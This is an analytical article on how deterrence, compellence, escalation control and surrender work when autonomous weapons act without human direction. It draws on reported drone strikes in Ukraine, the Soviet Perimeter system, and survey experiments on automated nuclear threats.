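# Deterrence, surrender and escalation control when weapons act without ongoing human direction

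## What do deterrence, escalation and surrender ask of an opponent?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, either by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. Governments also threaten opponents to make them undo something, try to keep wars from growing, and bargain over how wars end. Much of the theory behind these methods dates from the first decades of the Cold War, when American strategists such as Thomas Schelling, Glenn Snyder and Paul Kecskemeti asked how governments could use force, or the prospect of it, to influence one another. They wrote about governments that commanded people. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and in 2026 there were reports of such weapons killing people in Ukraine. Threats and settlements depend on an opponent who can hear a threat, weigh it and order a halt, so it matters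 which of these abilities remain when one side's weapons go on attacking after people have stopped directing them.

### Threats and the promises that go with them

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) uses the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke's definition of deterrence as persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. One way to do this is deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm after the act even if the act succeeds, as when a government promises to answer an invasion with nuclear strikes on the invader's cities. The other is deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail, for instance with dense air defences or a mined harbour. Snyder, who set out the distinction around 1960, thought that denial was often more credible because a defender clearly has reason to fight for its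 own territory but may have much less reason to retaliate when that would invite further retaliation.

Compellence is the use of threats to make an opponent do something, or stop something already begun. In October 1962 President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba and prepared air strikes to make the Soviet Union remove missiles it had already put there. Schelling, who coined the word, considered compellence harder than deterrence, partly because a government that gives in to it must do so publicly, while a deterred government can claim it never meant to attack. Sacks reports that Chinese military scholars use a concept of deterrence that includes compellence.

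A threat of either kind needs credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the threat is to be carried out. The target may therefore believe a bluff or doubt a sincere threat. A threat also needs an assurance that the punishment will not come if the target complies, because a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Kennedy paired his demand with an offer not to invade Cuba once the missiles had gone.

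A side that uses automatic weapons can undermine its own assurance that an opponent will be safe if it complies. Suppose a navy mines a harbour to force a government to accept terms, and the government accepts. Ships will still be in as much danger as before until the navy sweeps the mines or switches them off.

### How a conflict widens

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and strategists classify it by what leaders intended. Escalation is deliberate when a government takes a step knowing it will widen the war. In February 1917, for example, Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare. Its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war, but they calculated that Britain would starve first.

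Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command crossed into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border. American officials wanted to finish the war they were already fighting and judged that China would probably stay out. They had discounted a warning that Beijing passed through India's ambassador. China then sent in several hundred thousand soldiers.

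Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in authority intended. Hitler had forbidden bombing London without his personal order, but on the night of 24 August 1940 German bombers hit the city, by most accounts because they were off course. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night, and two weeks later Germany turned its main air effort against London, though historians dispute how far the stray bombs caused the change.

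Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. A threat can prevent deliberate escalation, because somebody weighs the step and chooses it. It does little against inadvertent escalation, where the actor does not think it is crossing a line. Knowing where the other side's lines are helps in that case. After an accident, someone has to notice the error, stop it from recurring and explain it to an enemy who has good reason to be suspicious.

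### Surrender as a bargain

Kecskemeti argued in *Strategic Surrender* (1958) that surrender is a bargain between winner and loser. A beaten army can usually still kill people. If the war runs to the last battle, the winner loses lives and time in that battle, and the loser forfeits whatever it still has. Both avoid these losses if the loser gives up its remaining power to hurt and the winner ends its attack.

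The loser can therefore bargain by offering to stop fighting, but only with the forces it controls. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner would lose another 9,000 people if it finished the war by force. Avoiding those deaths would justify some concession, perhaps a promise to leave the loser's civil government in place. Now suppose that weapons nobody can call off would cause 3,000 of the deaths. The loser can offer to prevent only 6,000, so the winner has less reason to make concessions. It has even less reason if it doubts that the loser can stop its ordinary forces.

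A single soldier who surrenders makes the same exchange, giving up the ability to fight in return for legal protection from attack. This status, called *hors de combat* (out of the fight), also covers anyone who is captured or incapacitated.

### Four requirements, and four kinds of force

Deterrence, compellence, escalation control and surrender differ in timing and purpose, but each works only if the opponent meets the following conditions.

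1. It must receive the message, whether that is a threat, an offer of terms or a white flag.
2. It must understand the message more or less as the sender meant it. Sacks makes receipt and correct interpretation the conditions of a successful signal, a signal being an act or statement meant to show intent or resolve, and he notes that leaders often misread signals because of their own biases.
3. It must value something that the other side can threaten or spare.
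4. It must be able to change what its forces do, soon enough for the change to matter.

These abilities can lie with the principal, meaning the government or commander whose purposes a force is meant to serve, or with the force itself. In an ordinary army both have them. A president can read a diplomatic note, and an infantry platoon can hear a demand to surrender. The table shows which abilities the force itself still has in four cases where the principal has stepped back from directing it.

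| Force | Receives a message? | Understands it? | Values anything? | Can change what it does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | No; it reacts to contact, or to a ship's noise, magnetism or pressure | No | No | Only if its builders fitted a timer or a remote switch |
| Missile after launch | Usually not; some cruise missiles have a data link to their own side | No | No | Usually not |
| Drone that picks its own target | Camera images only, if it has no radio | It matches images to the objects in its training | No | Only within its programming |
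| Human unit on pre-delegated orders | Yes, though perhaps not from its own leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its orders may forbid it |

The mine and the missile look much alike in the table, but a mine can stay dangerous for years, while an intercontinental ballistic missile flies for about half an hour. Nobody can recall the missile, but a person chose its target shortly before launch, and after impact there is nothing left to call off. Mines have sunk ships long after the wars in which navies laid them. The government that laid them can hear an opponent's threats and accept all its demands, and still have no quick way to make the area safe.

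When a drone picks its own target, no human chooses whom it strikes, as with a mine, but its life is short, closer to a missile's. Threatening to destroy it achieves nothing, since it is built to explode. But a small drone stays in the air for only minutes or hours, and its principal decides again at each launch, so the principal can still withhold the next one. Longer endurance would gradually remove that advantage, as would launching several thousand drones at once, because there might then be no next launch to withhold.

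Pre-delegation gives a human unit authority in advance to use force if it loses contact with the leadership or a stated condition is met. The best-known example is the British prime minister's "letters of last resort", which are kept sealed aboard the country's nuclear missile submarines for their commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government. A submarine's crew could understand an enemy's offer of terms. Its members have lives and families that an enemy could threaten or spare, and they are physically able to hold fire. But they may not have a message they can trust, because an order to stand down from an unknown sender could be a trick. Their limits come from orders and lost communications, and unlike a mine, people can sometimes recognise that their orders no longer fit the situation.

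This suggests that losing control of weapons weakens deterrence less than it weakens the other methods. A threat made before anyone lays the mine or launches the drone goes to a principal who meets all four conditions. Compellence and surrender usually come after the weapons are operating, and both require a principal who can stop those weapons.

### Human control in, on and out of the loop

How much a principal can stop depends on how closely people supervise the weapon. The process of finding, choosing and attacking a target is usually called the "loop", and the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) describes three levels of control within it. A weapon with a human in the loop, such as a pistol, does nothing until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine makes some decisions itself, but a person can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets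 after activation without human intervention or control.

The entry treats the boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as a matter of degree. It classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area as out of the loop because the gun both selects and engages its targets, even though a commander can turn it off. It classes the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor the same way, because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's. Others would put Phalanx on the loop, since a crew watches it and can halt it.

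For bargaining, whether a commander can switch a weapon off matters more than how the weapon is classified. A commander can honour a ceasefire with a gun that picks its own targets if it has a working off switch, but not while drones that carry no radio are still flying. The switch also has to be usable in time. In a two-second engagement, a right to intervene may make little difference, though it can still prevent the next engagement.

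### What is in use in late 2026

Both Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision in drones on a large scale, but mainly for the last stretch of an attack. An operator picks the target, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it after jamming cuts the link. Two reported cases involve more autonomy than this, but the evidence is better for one than the other and conclusive for neither.

The earlier case is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. *New Scientist* reported it on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. The Ukrainian news site Главком reports in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* that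 he described a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to full autonomy, which he called "Terminator" mode. They were to search a stretch of the front and destroy whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy's summary of the result: "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

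Almost all of this rests on one man's account. There is no footage of the attack, and the deaths were inferred from what the piloted drones later found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator in control, but he had no part in the test, so his statement is not evidence either way. Kokhanovskyy himself said that a Defence Ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had kept the technology out of wider use, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. Some commentary has since dropped the caveats. *AI Is Killing Autonomously.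 Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants.

The later case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, a cheap fixed-wing model, exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* published an investigation in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian officials and investigators believe that no operator chose the final target. The drone was flying in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drones also carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The investigators said that an unencrypted module let them read the terrain images used for navigation and the code, which showed what kinds of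 object the software had learned to attack.

The code is the most important evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone without a radio could be following a programmed route. But the public has only the word of Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the code for what it contains, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The American reporters checked only the hardware of two similar drones that had failed to explode. They photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. The article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of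 civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system.

People also seem to have decided more at Zaporizhzhia than near Bakhmut. Kokhanovskyy's operators picked an area and left everything in it to the software. According to the Ukrainian account, the Russian operators picked a particular petrol station, and the software then looked for an object there, probably the propane tanks. The drone seems to have missed, since it hit the wall of a neighbouring building. If the account is right, nobody in the Russian command could have called that drone off once it was on its way. But the drones came in waves, so the command could still have cancelled the next wave.

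Neither case shows that such weapons are reliable or common. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them at Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were running their own tests in Russian-held Crimea, though Meduza had found no reports of deaths there. In Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Bondar judged that the technology still fell short of its promise. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports more recent comments to the BBC by Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. Lee said that Russia was already using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and the larger Geran drones against Kyiv, and that their automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors.

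## Does handing a threat to a machine make it more believable?

Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin the government that made them. If Russia fired nuclear weapons at Britain, Britain could fire back from its submarines, so a Russian leader who had threatened such a strike would have strong reasons not to order it. A system that launches automatically would remove that final decision from the leader. The argument that this makes the threat more believable goes back to American strategists' work on bargaining around 1960.

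### Gaining by giving up control

A commitment is a step someone takes to remove or penalise one of their own later choices so that others will believe a threat or promise. Schelling explained the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather lose than crash, so neither can easily convince the other that they will keep going. But a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, they know they must swerve to avoid a crash.

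Governments can rarely give up control so completely, but Schelling thought that a weaker step, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance", could also work. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountain climbers on one rope. A climber's threat to jump is not believable, because both would die. But the climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the partner may give in rather than share the risk. Similarly, a government in a nuclear crisis can put its missiles on high alert, which makes an unplanned launch more likely.

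Political scientists disagree about whether such methods can win concessions. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann combined statistics with case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. They argue that nuclear blackmail rarely works because few governments believe it. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

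High alerts, public ultimatums and pre-delegation to officers all raise the risk of nuclear war, but unless there is an accident, somebody still has to choose to fire. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation goes further, because a computer doesn't factor in the consequences of nuclear war unless it is programmed to. People still have to build the system, switch it on and leave it on, but automation changes when they make the dangerous choice. Switching on a system that may never fire is easier than ordering a strike that invites annihilation, so an opponent may find it easier to believe that a leader would do it.

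### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, took this reasoning to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer and a network of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. He thought the machine would do well on most of these counts, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. A single failure of deterrence would kill everyone, including people in countries outside the quarrel, and nobody would have a chance to reconsider.

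A machine of this kind also needs an exact rule. Counting nuclear explosions is fairly simple, but to forbid the invasion of an ally, a government's programmers would have to settle in advance whether a border skirmish, soldiers without insignia or a blockade counts. A human leader can leave the threshold vague and decide later. An opponent facing a machine has to guess where the programmers put it. Two governments with such machines could also choose rules that conflict.

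Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) illustrates another flaw in automatic threats. A rogue American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, which has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it. A threat can change an opponent's decision only if the opponent knows about it. A secret doomsday machine is therefore worse than none, because its owner gives up the freedom to hold back without deterring anyone.

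Announcing the machine only partly solves this, since a government could announce one it had never built, or keep a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more credible through a test, public statements that would be embarrassing to abandon, or private messages to the target. But a test shows only that the system can work, not that it is on today or that nobody has kept an override. An opponent who could inspect the system closely enough to be sure of that might also learn how to disable it.

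### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine and kept it secret. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what seemed an ordinary test. Bruce Blair (1993), a nuclear analyst at the Brookings Institution, revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the launches were part of an exercise of a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the Soviet leadership. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, called Perimeter but often known as Dead Hand, and American officials corroborated key details. Blair's account and later ones give roughly this sequence.

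1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the general staff sent a message that switched the system on. The message contained part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles.
2. **Sensors.** Instruments that measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. **Contact with the leadership.** If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too.
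4. **Transfer of authority.** The power to launch then passed to duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. **Launch.** Special rockets carrying radio transmitters took off and flew for about 30 minutes over the missile fields, broadcasting orders to fire. The missiles could respond without any action by their local crews.

People therefore remained in the system, but accounts differ on how much they decided. Blair described a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the equipment assembled the launch order itself. In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, says that Soviet planners designed a fully automatic version but then decided to leave the final step to three officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker. In a passage from his book quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*,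 he writes that the officers "could" launch once all the conditions held. This wording suggests that they could also have refused, though the situation has never arisen.

Perimeter's secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant mainly to reassure Soviet leaders rather than to deter an attack. They feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, and a leader with that fear is tempted to fire at the first warning, before anyone can check whether it is real. With Perimeter on, a leader could wait, because retaliation no longer depended on the leader's survival.

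In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin say Perimeter had a second purpose, to discourage the United States from targeting the Soviet leadership. They say that Washington learned of the system and signaled through US nuclear doctrine that it would not target those leaders directly, but they do not say when this happened. If they are right, Perimeter may have had some deterrent effect, but only after Washington learned of it.

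Perimeter also differed from Kahn's machine because it required several conditions to be met at once, so one faulty sensor could not have started a war. But a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might have met two of them together, by setting off the seismic sensors and cutting the leadership's communications. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

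The United States relied more on people for the same purpose. Blair reported that from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### Why a believable threat can still fail

Even if a government announces its machine and the target believes the announcement, the target will still compare the possible consequences of defying the threat with those of giving in.

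Let *p* be the chance of a strike if the target defies the threat, *q* the chance if it complies, *D* the damage from a strike, and *S* the stake, meaning what the target loses by giving in. Defiance costs the target *pD* on average. Compliance costs *S* + *qD*, because the target gives up the stake and still runs the risk *q*. The target therefore yields only if

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *S*.

With damage of 100 and a stake of 10, the difference between *p* and *q* must exceed 0.10. Now imagine a machine with a 1% risk each day of launching on a false alarm. The chance that it gets through 30 days without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. The target thus runs a 26% risk over the month even if it complies fully. If the total risk under defiance is 30%, giving in reduces the danger by only 4 percentage points. These invented figures show how the result depends on false alarms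 and on the off switch:

| Threat | Risk if target defies (*p*) | Risk if target complies (*q*) | Average cost of defying | Average cost of complying | Does the target yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine stays on for 30 days whatever the target does | 30% | 26% | 30 | 36 | No |
| Same machine, but its owner switches it off three days after the target complies | 30% | 3% | 30 | 13 | Yes |
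| Human leader keeps control | 15% | 1% | 15 | 11 | Yes |

In the table, the target thinks the machine is twice as likely to strike as the human leader, yet the human leader's threat succeeds and the machine's fails unless its owner can switch it off. A machine that gives false alarms may strike a target that has complied, like a car that may veer into the other lane after the opponent has swerved. The usual game of chicken leaves out this risk, because a driver who swerves is safe even if the other car has no steering wheel.

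The 1% daily false-alarm rate is deliberately high, but lowering it would not by itself make the threat work. At 0.1% a day, the false-alarm risk over a month would be about 3%. The total risk under defiance would also fall, from 30% to about 8%, because false alarms made up most of it, so defiance would still add only about 5 points. Without an off switch, the threat works only if defiance makes a strike much more likely. If defiance made a strike certain, it would add 74 points even at the 1% rate. The machine therefore has to fire reliably when the target crosses the line and reliably hold fire when it does not. The owner also has a strong interest in avoiding false alarms, because one that started a nuclear war would bring retaliation.

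An off switch restores the assurance that compliance will bring safety, but it weakens the commitment, because a target that knows about the switch may hope that the owner will use it before the machine fires. Ideally, the owner would be unable to stop the machine until the target complied and able to stop it immediately afterwards. The target would also need to be sure of both, and an announcement could not easily prove them.

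### What British MPs and the public made of an automated threat

No government is known to have openly used an automatic nuclear launch system to extract concessions, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

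In the version without automation, Putin decides whether to launch. In the automated version, he also announces that Russian artificial intelligence systems will launch a weapon if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents to the first survey also read that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, from the later surveys because a real system might have a human override.

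They measured credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support crossing it. They also asked how likely Russia was to use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line. The table gives the effect of automation on each answer.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
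|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Comparison | Different people judged each version | Different people judged each version | Each MP judged both versions |
| Perceived chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Higher | No significant change; about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
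| Perceived chance of a mistaken strike | Up more than 13 points | Higher | No significant change |

Members of the public found the automated threat more credible in both surveys, but it made them significantly less willing to cross the line in the first one only. In that survey, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42% and 47%.

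MPs showed the reverse pattern. They were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, although they did not think a strike significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could reason with, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. If the second explanation is right, automation could help a threat succeed without making it more believable. The result also calls for caution because the sample is small, and 9 points among 117 MPs is about ten people.

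The 2023 survey results are also hard to reconcile with the formula for when a target yields. Automation raised the perceived risk under defiance by about 12 points and the perceived risk under compliance by about 13. The gap between the two hardly changed, so under the formula respondents should have been no more willing to back down, but they were. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may encourage a target to give in. That makes sense if giving in would lead Russia to switch the system off, but the threat included no such promise. Respondents may have assumed Russia would do so anyway, or they may have reacted to the overall danger rather than the difference between the two risks.

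The surveys also told respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed both Putin's order and that the automated system was on, which removed the uncertainty that would probably trouble a real government most. Outside an experiment, the agencies might disagree, or might find a launch system but be unable to tell whether Putin had kept an override. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could weaken the threat, but leave the size of the effect to later research. Respondents to the automated version also read about an additional public announcement and another step that Putin had already taken. Some of that version's effect could therefore come from Putin seeming more determined, regardless of what respondents thought about computers.

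Stating the nuclear threat openly may matter more than automating it. In Schwartz and Horowitz's earlier draft, respondents also judged a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of a nuclear strike at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after an automated one.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, summarise the experiments as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That fits the first public survey, but it leaves out the MPs' answers on credibility and the second public survey's weaker result on effectiveness. They also distinguish defensive from offensive uses. Perimeter was defensive because it was meant to ensure retaliation for a nuclear attack, while the threat in the Estonian scenario is offensive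 because it protects a conquest. Automation can add more credibility to offensive threats, since most governments already believe that a nuclear-armed state would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its homeland.

For the same reason, the results may not carry over to drones and other conventional weapons, a question Schwartz and Horowitz leave open. Governments often carry out threats of conventional attack because doing so is not suicidal. If a government says its drones will strike any ship entering a strait, automating the drones may not make the warning much more believable. But automated drones could also fire by mistake on ships that stay outside the strait, which could give ships less reason to comply.

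### Should the United States build a Dead Hand?

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for the defensive purpose because they worry that a president has less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes, a submarine-launched one takes about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. An enemy that expected to paralyse American command before the president could give an order might be more tempted to strike.

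Lowther and McGiffin considered four remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by moving missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, who would then have as little time to respond as the United States and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in each of these three. The fourth option was a system that would detect an attack, select a response from a list the president had already approved, and order it. Unlike Perimeter, it would not wait until contact with the leadership was lost.

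Matt Field's report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Strangelove redux* (2019), summed up the proposal as giving artificial intelligence "control over the launch button". Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in War on the Rocks, described a more limited system. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warnings faster and remind the president of the relevant choice. In automatic mode, it would match an incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary so, which would avoid the problem of a deterrent the adversary doesn't know about.

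They present this as a way to preserve the president's authority, and it would preserve the choice of response. But in automatic mode, software would still judge whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. A president who had approved a response to 200 incoming missiles would not have approved a launch triggered by a sensor error that looked like 200 missiles.

Critics of nuclear automation often cite an error of this kind from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Even researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make nuclear forces safer in other ways want a person to make this judgement. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, see uses for AI in many parts of nuclear deterrence but insist that accountable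 humans must decide on any nuclear strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls on the major nuclear-armed states to formally commit to human control.

To guard against errors, Lowther and McGiffin propose in their follow-up that several algorithms of different design assess each signal, and that a human step in whenever the algorithms disagree. The United States already uses similar redundancy when it checks satellite warnings of a launch against radar. Using several algorithms would help if they did not share a weakness, but algorithms reading the same faulty sensor could all be wrong together. Engineers also cannot train or test them on a real nuclear war. The safeguard also takes time, which the system is supposed to save. In an ambiguous attack, where the algorithms are most likely to disagree, the decision would go back to a president who had lost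 some of the six minutes.

Hacking is another danger. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave some teams a way to exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command. Many teams used the exploit, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams that had it launched a nuclear attack. An automated launch system would give an attacker more to interfere with and leave people less time to notice the interference.

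A six-minute warning is also a weaker reason to automate retaliation than it sounds. The United States keeps nuclear missile submarines at sea that an enemy would struggle to find, so it could still retaliate after enemy warheads land. It would need someone with authority to give the order and a way to get that order to the submarines. Stronger communications and a clear line of presidential succession would address that need without relying on software to identify an attack. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership, but an automatic counterattack would not stop warheads already in flight.

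Lowther and McGiffin expect that telling an adversary the automatic mode is on will encourage restraint, and it might if Russian leaders trusted the system not to fire by mistake. But if they thought a false alarm was likely, restraint would protect them less, and they would have a reason to attack the system's sensors and command posts before it could launch.

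## Can a machine receive a warning, and what does its behaviour tell the other side?

Deterring an attack by autonomous weapons is easiest before anyone releases them, because the person deciding whether to do so can still weigh a threat against what the attack would gain. Wright (2025) notes that Western doctrine, many Western scholars and the Chinese military text *Science of Military Strategy* all treat deterrence as an effect on the opponent's psychology. A threat can't have that effect on a drone in flight, which only follows its program.

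Threats can also influence the people who write a weapon's attack rules, though usually long before the crisis in which those rules matter. Engineers and officers might decide in peacetime that an armed drone boat must not fire on ships of neutral countries, because they expect those countries to retaliate. The boat then follows the rule whenever it can identify the ships. But if a neutral country makes a new threat after the war begins, the threat has no effect on boats already at sea unless someone can send them new software.

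Once a weapon has been released, a threat can change what it does only if the weapon's rules take account of threats. Suppose the designers program the drone boat to turn back whenever another ship points a fire-control radar at it, which ships often do before shooting. Pointing the radar at the boat would then make an attack less likely, as a threat is meant to, even though the boat has no fear of sinking. But an enemy who learned the rule could make every boat turn back with a cheap transmitter that imitates the radar, which gives designers a reason to make weapons hard to warn off.

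The only option against a weapon without such a rule is denial, for instance by jamming it or shooting it down. While the weapon is in the air, denial is simply defence, because it persuades nobody. It can still deter the principal from launching more weapons if enough of the first ones fail.

### Four paths for a signal

Signals in war used to pass from one person to another, even when the signal was a ship's movement or a shell across the bows. Now that software directs some forces, the sender, the receiver or both may be machines. The table shows how three signals can go wrong in each of these cases. A warning shot is a deliberate miss that threatens a hit. A pause in attacks invites talks, and a partial withdrawal shows restraint without giving up the ability to fight.

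| Path | Warning shot | Pause in attacks | Partial withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | The target takes the miss for bad aim | The target thinks the sender is short of ammunition | The target expects a new attack from another direction |
| Person to machine | The software classifies the shot as an attack and returns fire, or does not register it | The software has no rule about pauses and keeps attacking | The software goes on attacking the units that stay, and perhaps those that leave |
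| Machine to person | Officers cannot tell whether the weapon missed on purpose | Officers cannot tell an ordered halt from a fault or a lack of targets | Officers do not know whether a commander recalled the vehicles or their batteries ran low |
| Machine to machine | Each system returns the other's fire before anyone learns that the first shot was a warning | One system uses the lull to advance, and the other resumes firing | One system detects a gap and moves into it |

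People often misread one another. In May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam for about five days to see how Hanoi would respond. American diplomats in Moscow delivered a note about the pause to the North Vietnamese embassy, which sent it back, and Hanoi called the pause a trick. The attempt failed, but Hanoi knew that Washington was trying to communicate, and Washington tried again with a longer pause that December.

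A machine may not recognise a signal at all. James Johnson, a political scientist who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that software programmed to pursue tactical advantage might ignore an enemy's attempt to calm a situation, or treat it as preparation for an attack. De-escalation is hard to convey because it often looks like something else. An enemy may reinforce one front while offering talks, to show that it is willing to settle but not desperate. A column of tanks driving away might be making a peace gesture or moving to a better position. A human officer would judge partly by what the enemy's foreign minister said that morning, but targeting software that works from camera images has no access to that statement.

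Signals agreed in advance would help. If two navies agreed that a vessel showing two green lights with its engines stopped was standing down, they could program every drone boat to hold fire when it detected one. Software might follow such a rule more consistently than frightened sailors would. However, a ship could cheat by showing the lights to get close.

When a machine acts without ongoing human direction, the other side has to work out whether anyone intended its behaviour as a signal. Suppose drones hunting for vehicles find nothing to attack on 60% of days, and each day is independent of the last. Any three days would then all be quiet by chance about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the enemy could easily overlook a three-day ceasefire offer, or mistake an ordinary lull for one. Ten quiet days would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A government that wants the enemy to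 recognise a pause as deliberate must therefore make it longer or announce it. Asking about a strange move afterwards may not help much. Sacks points out that neural networks give little insight into how they reach a decision, so the weapon's own side may be unable to explain it.

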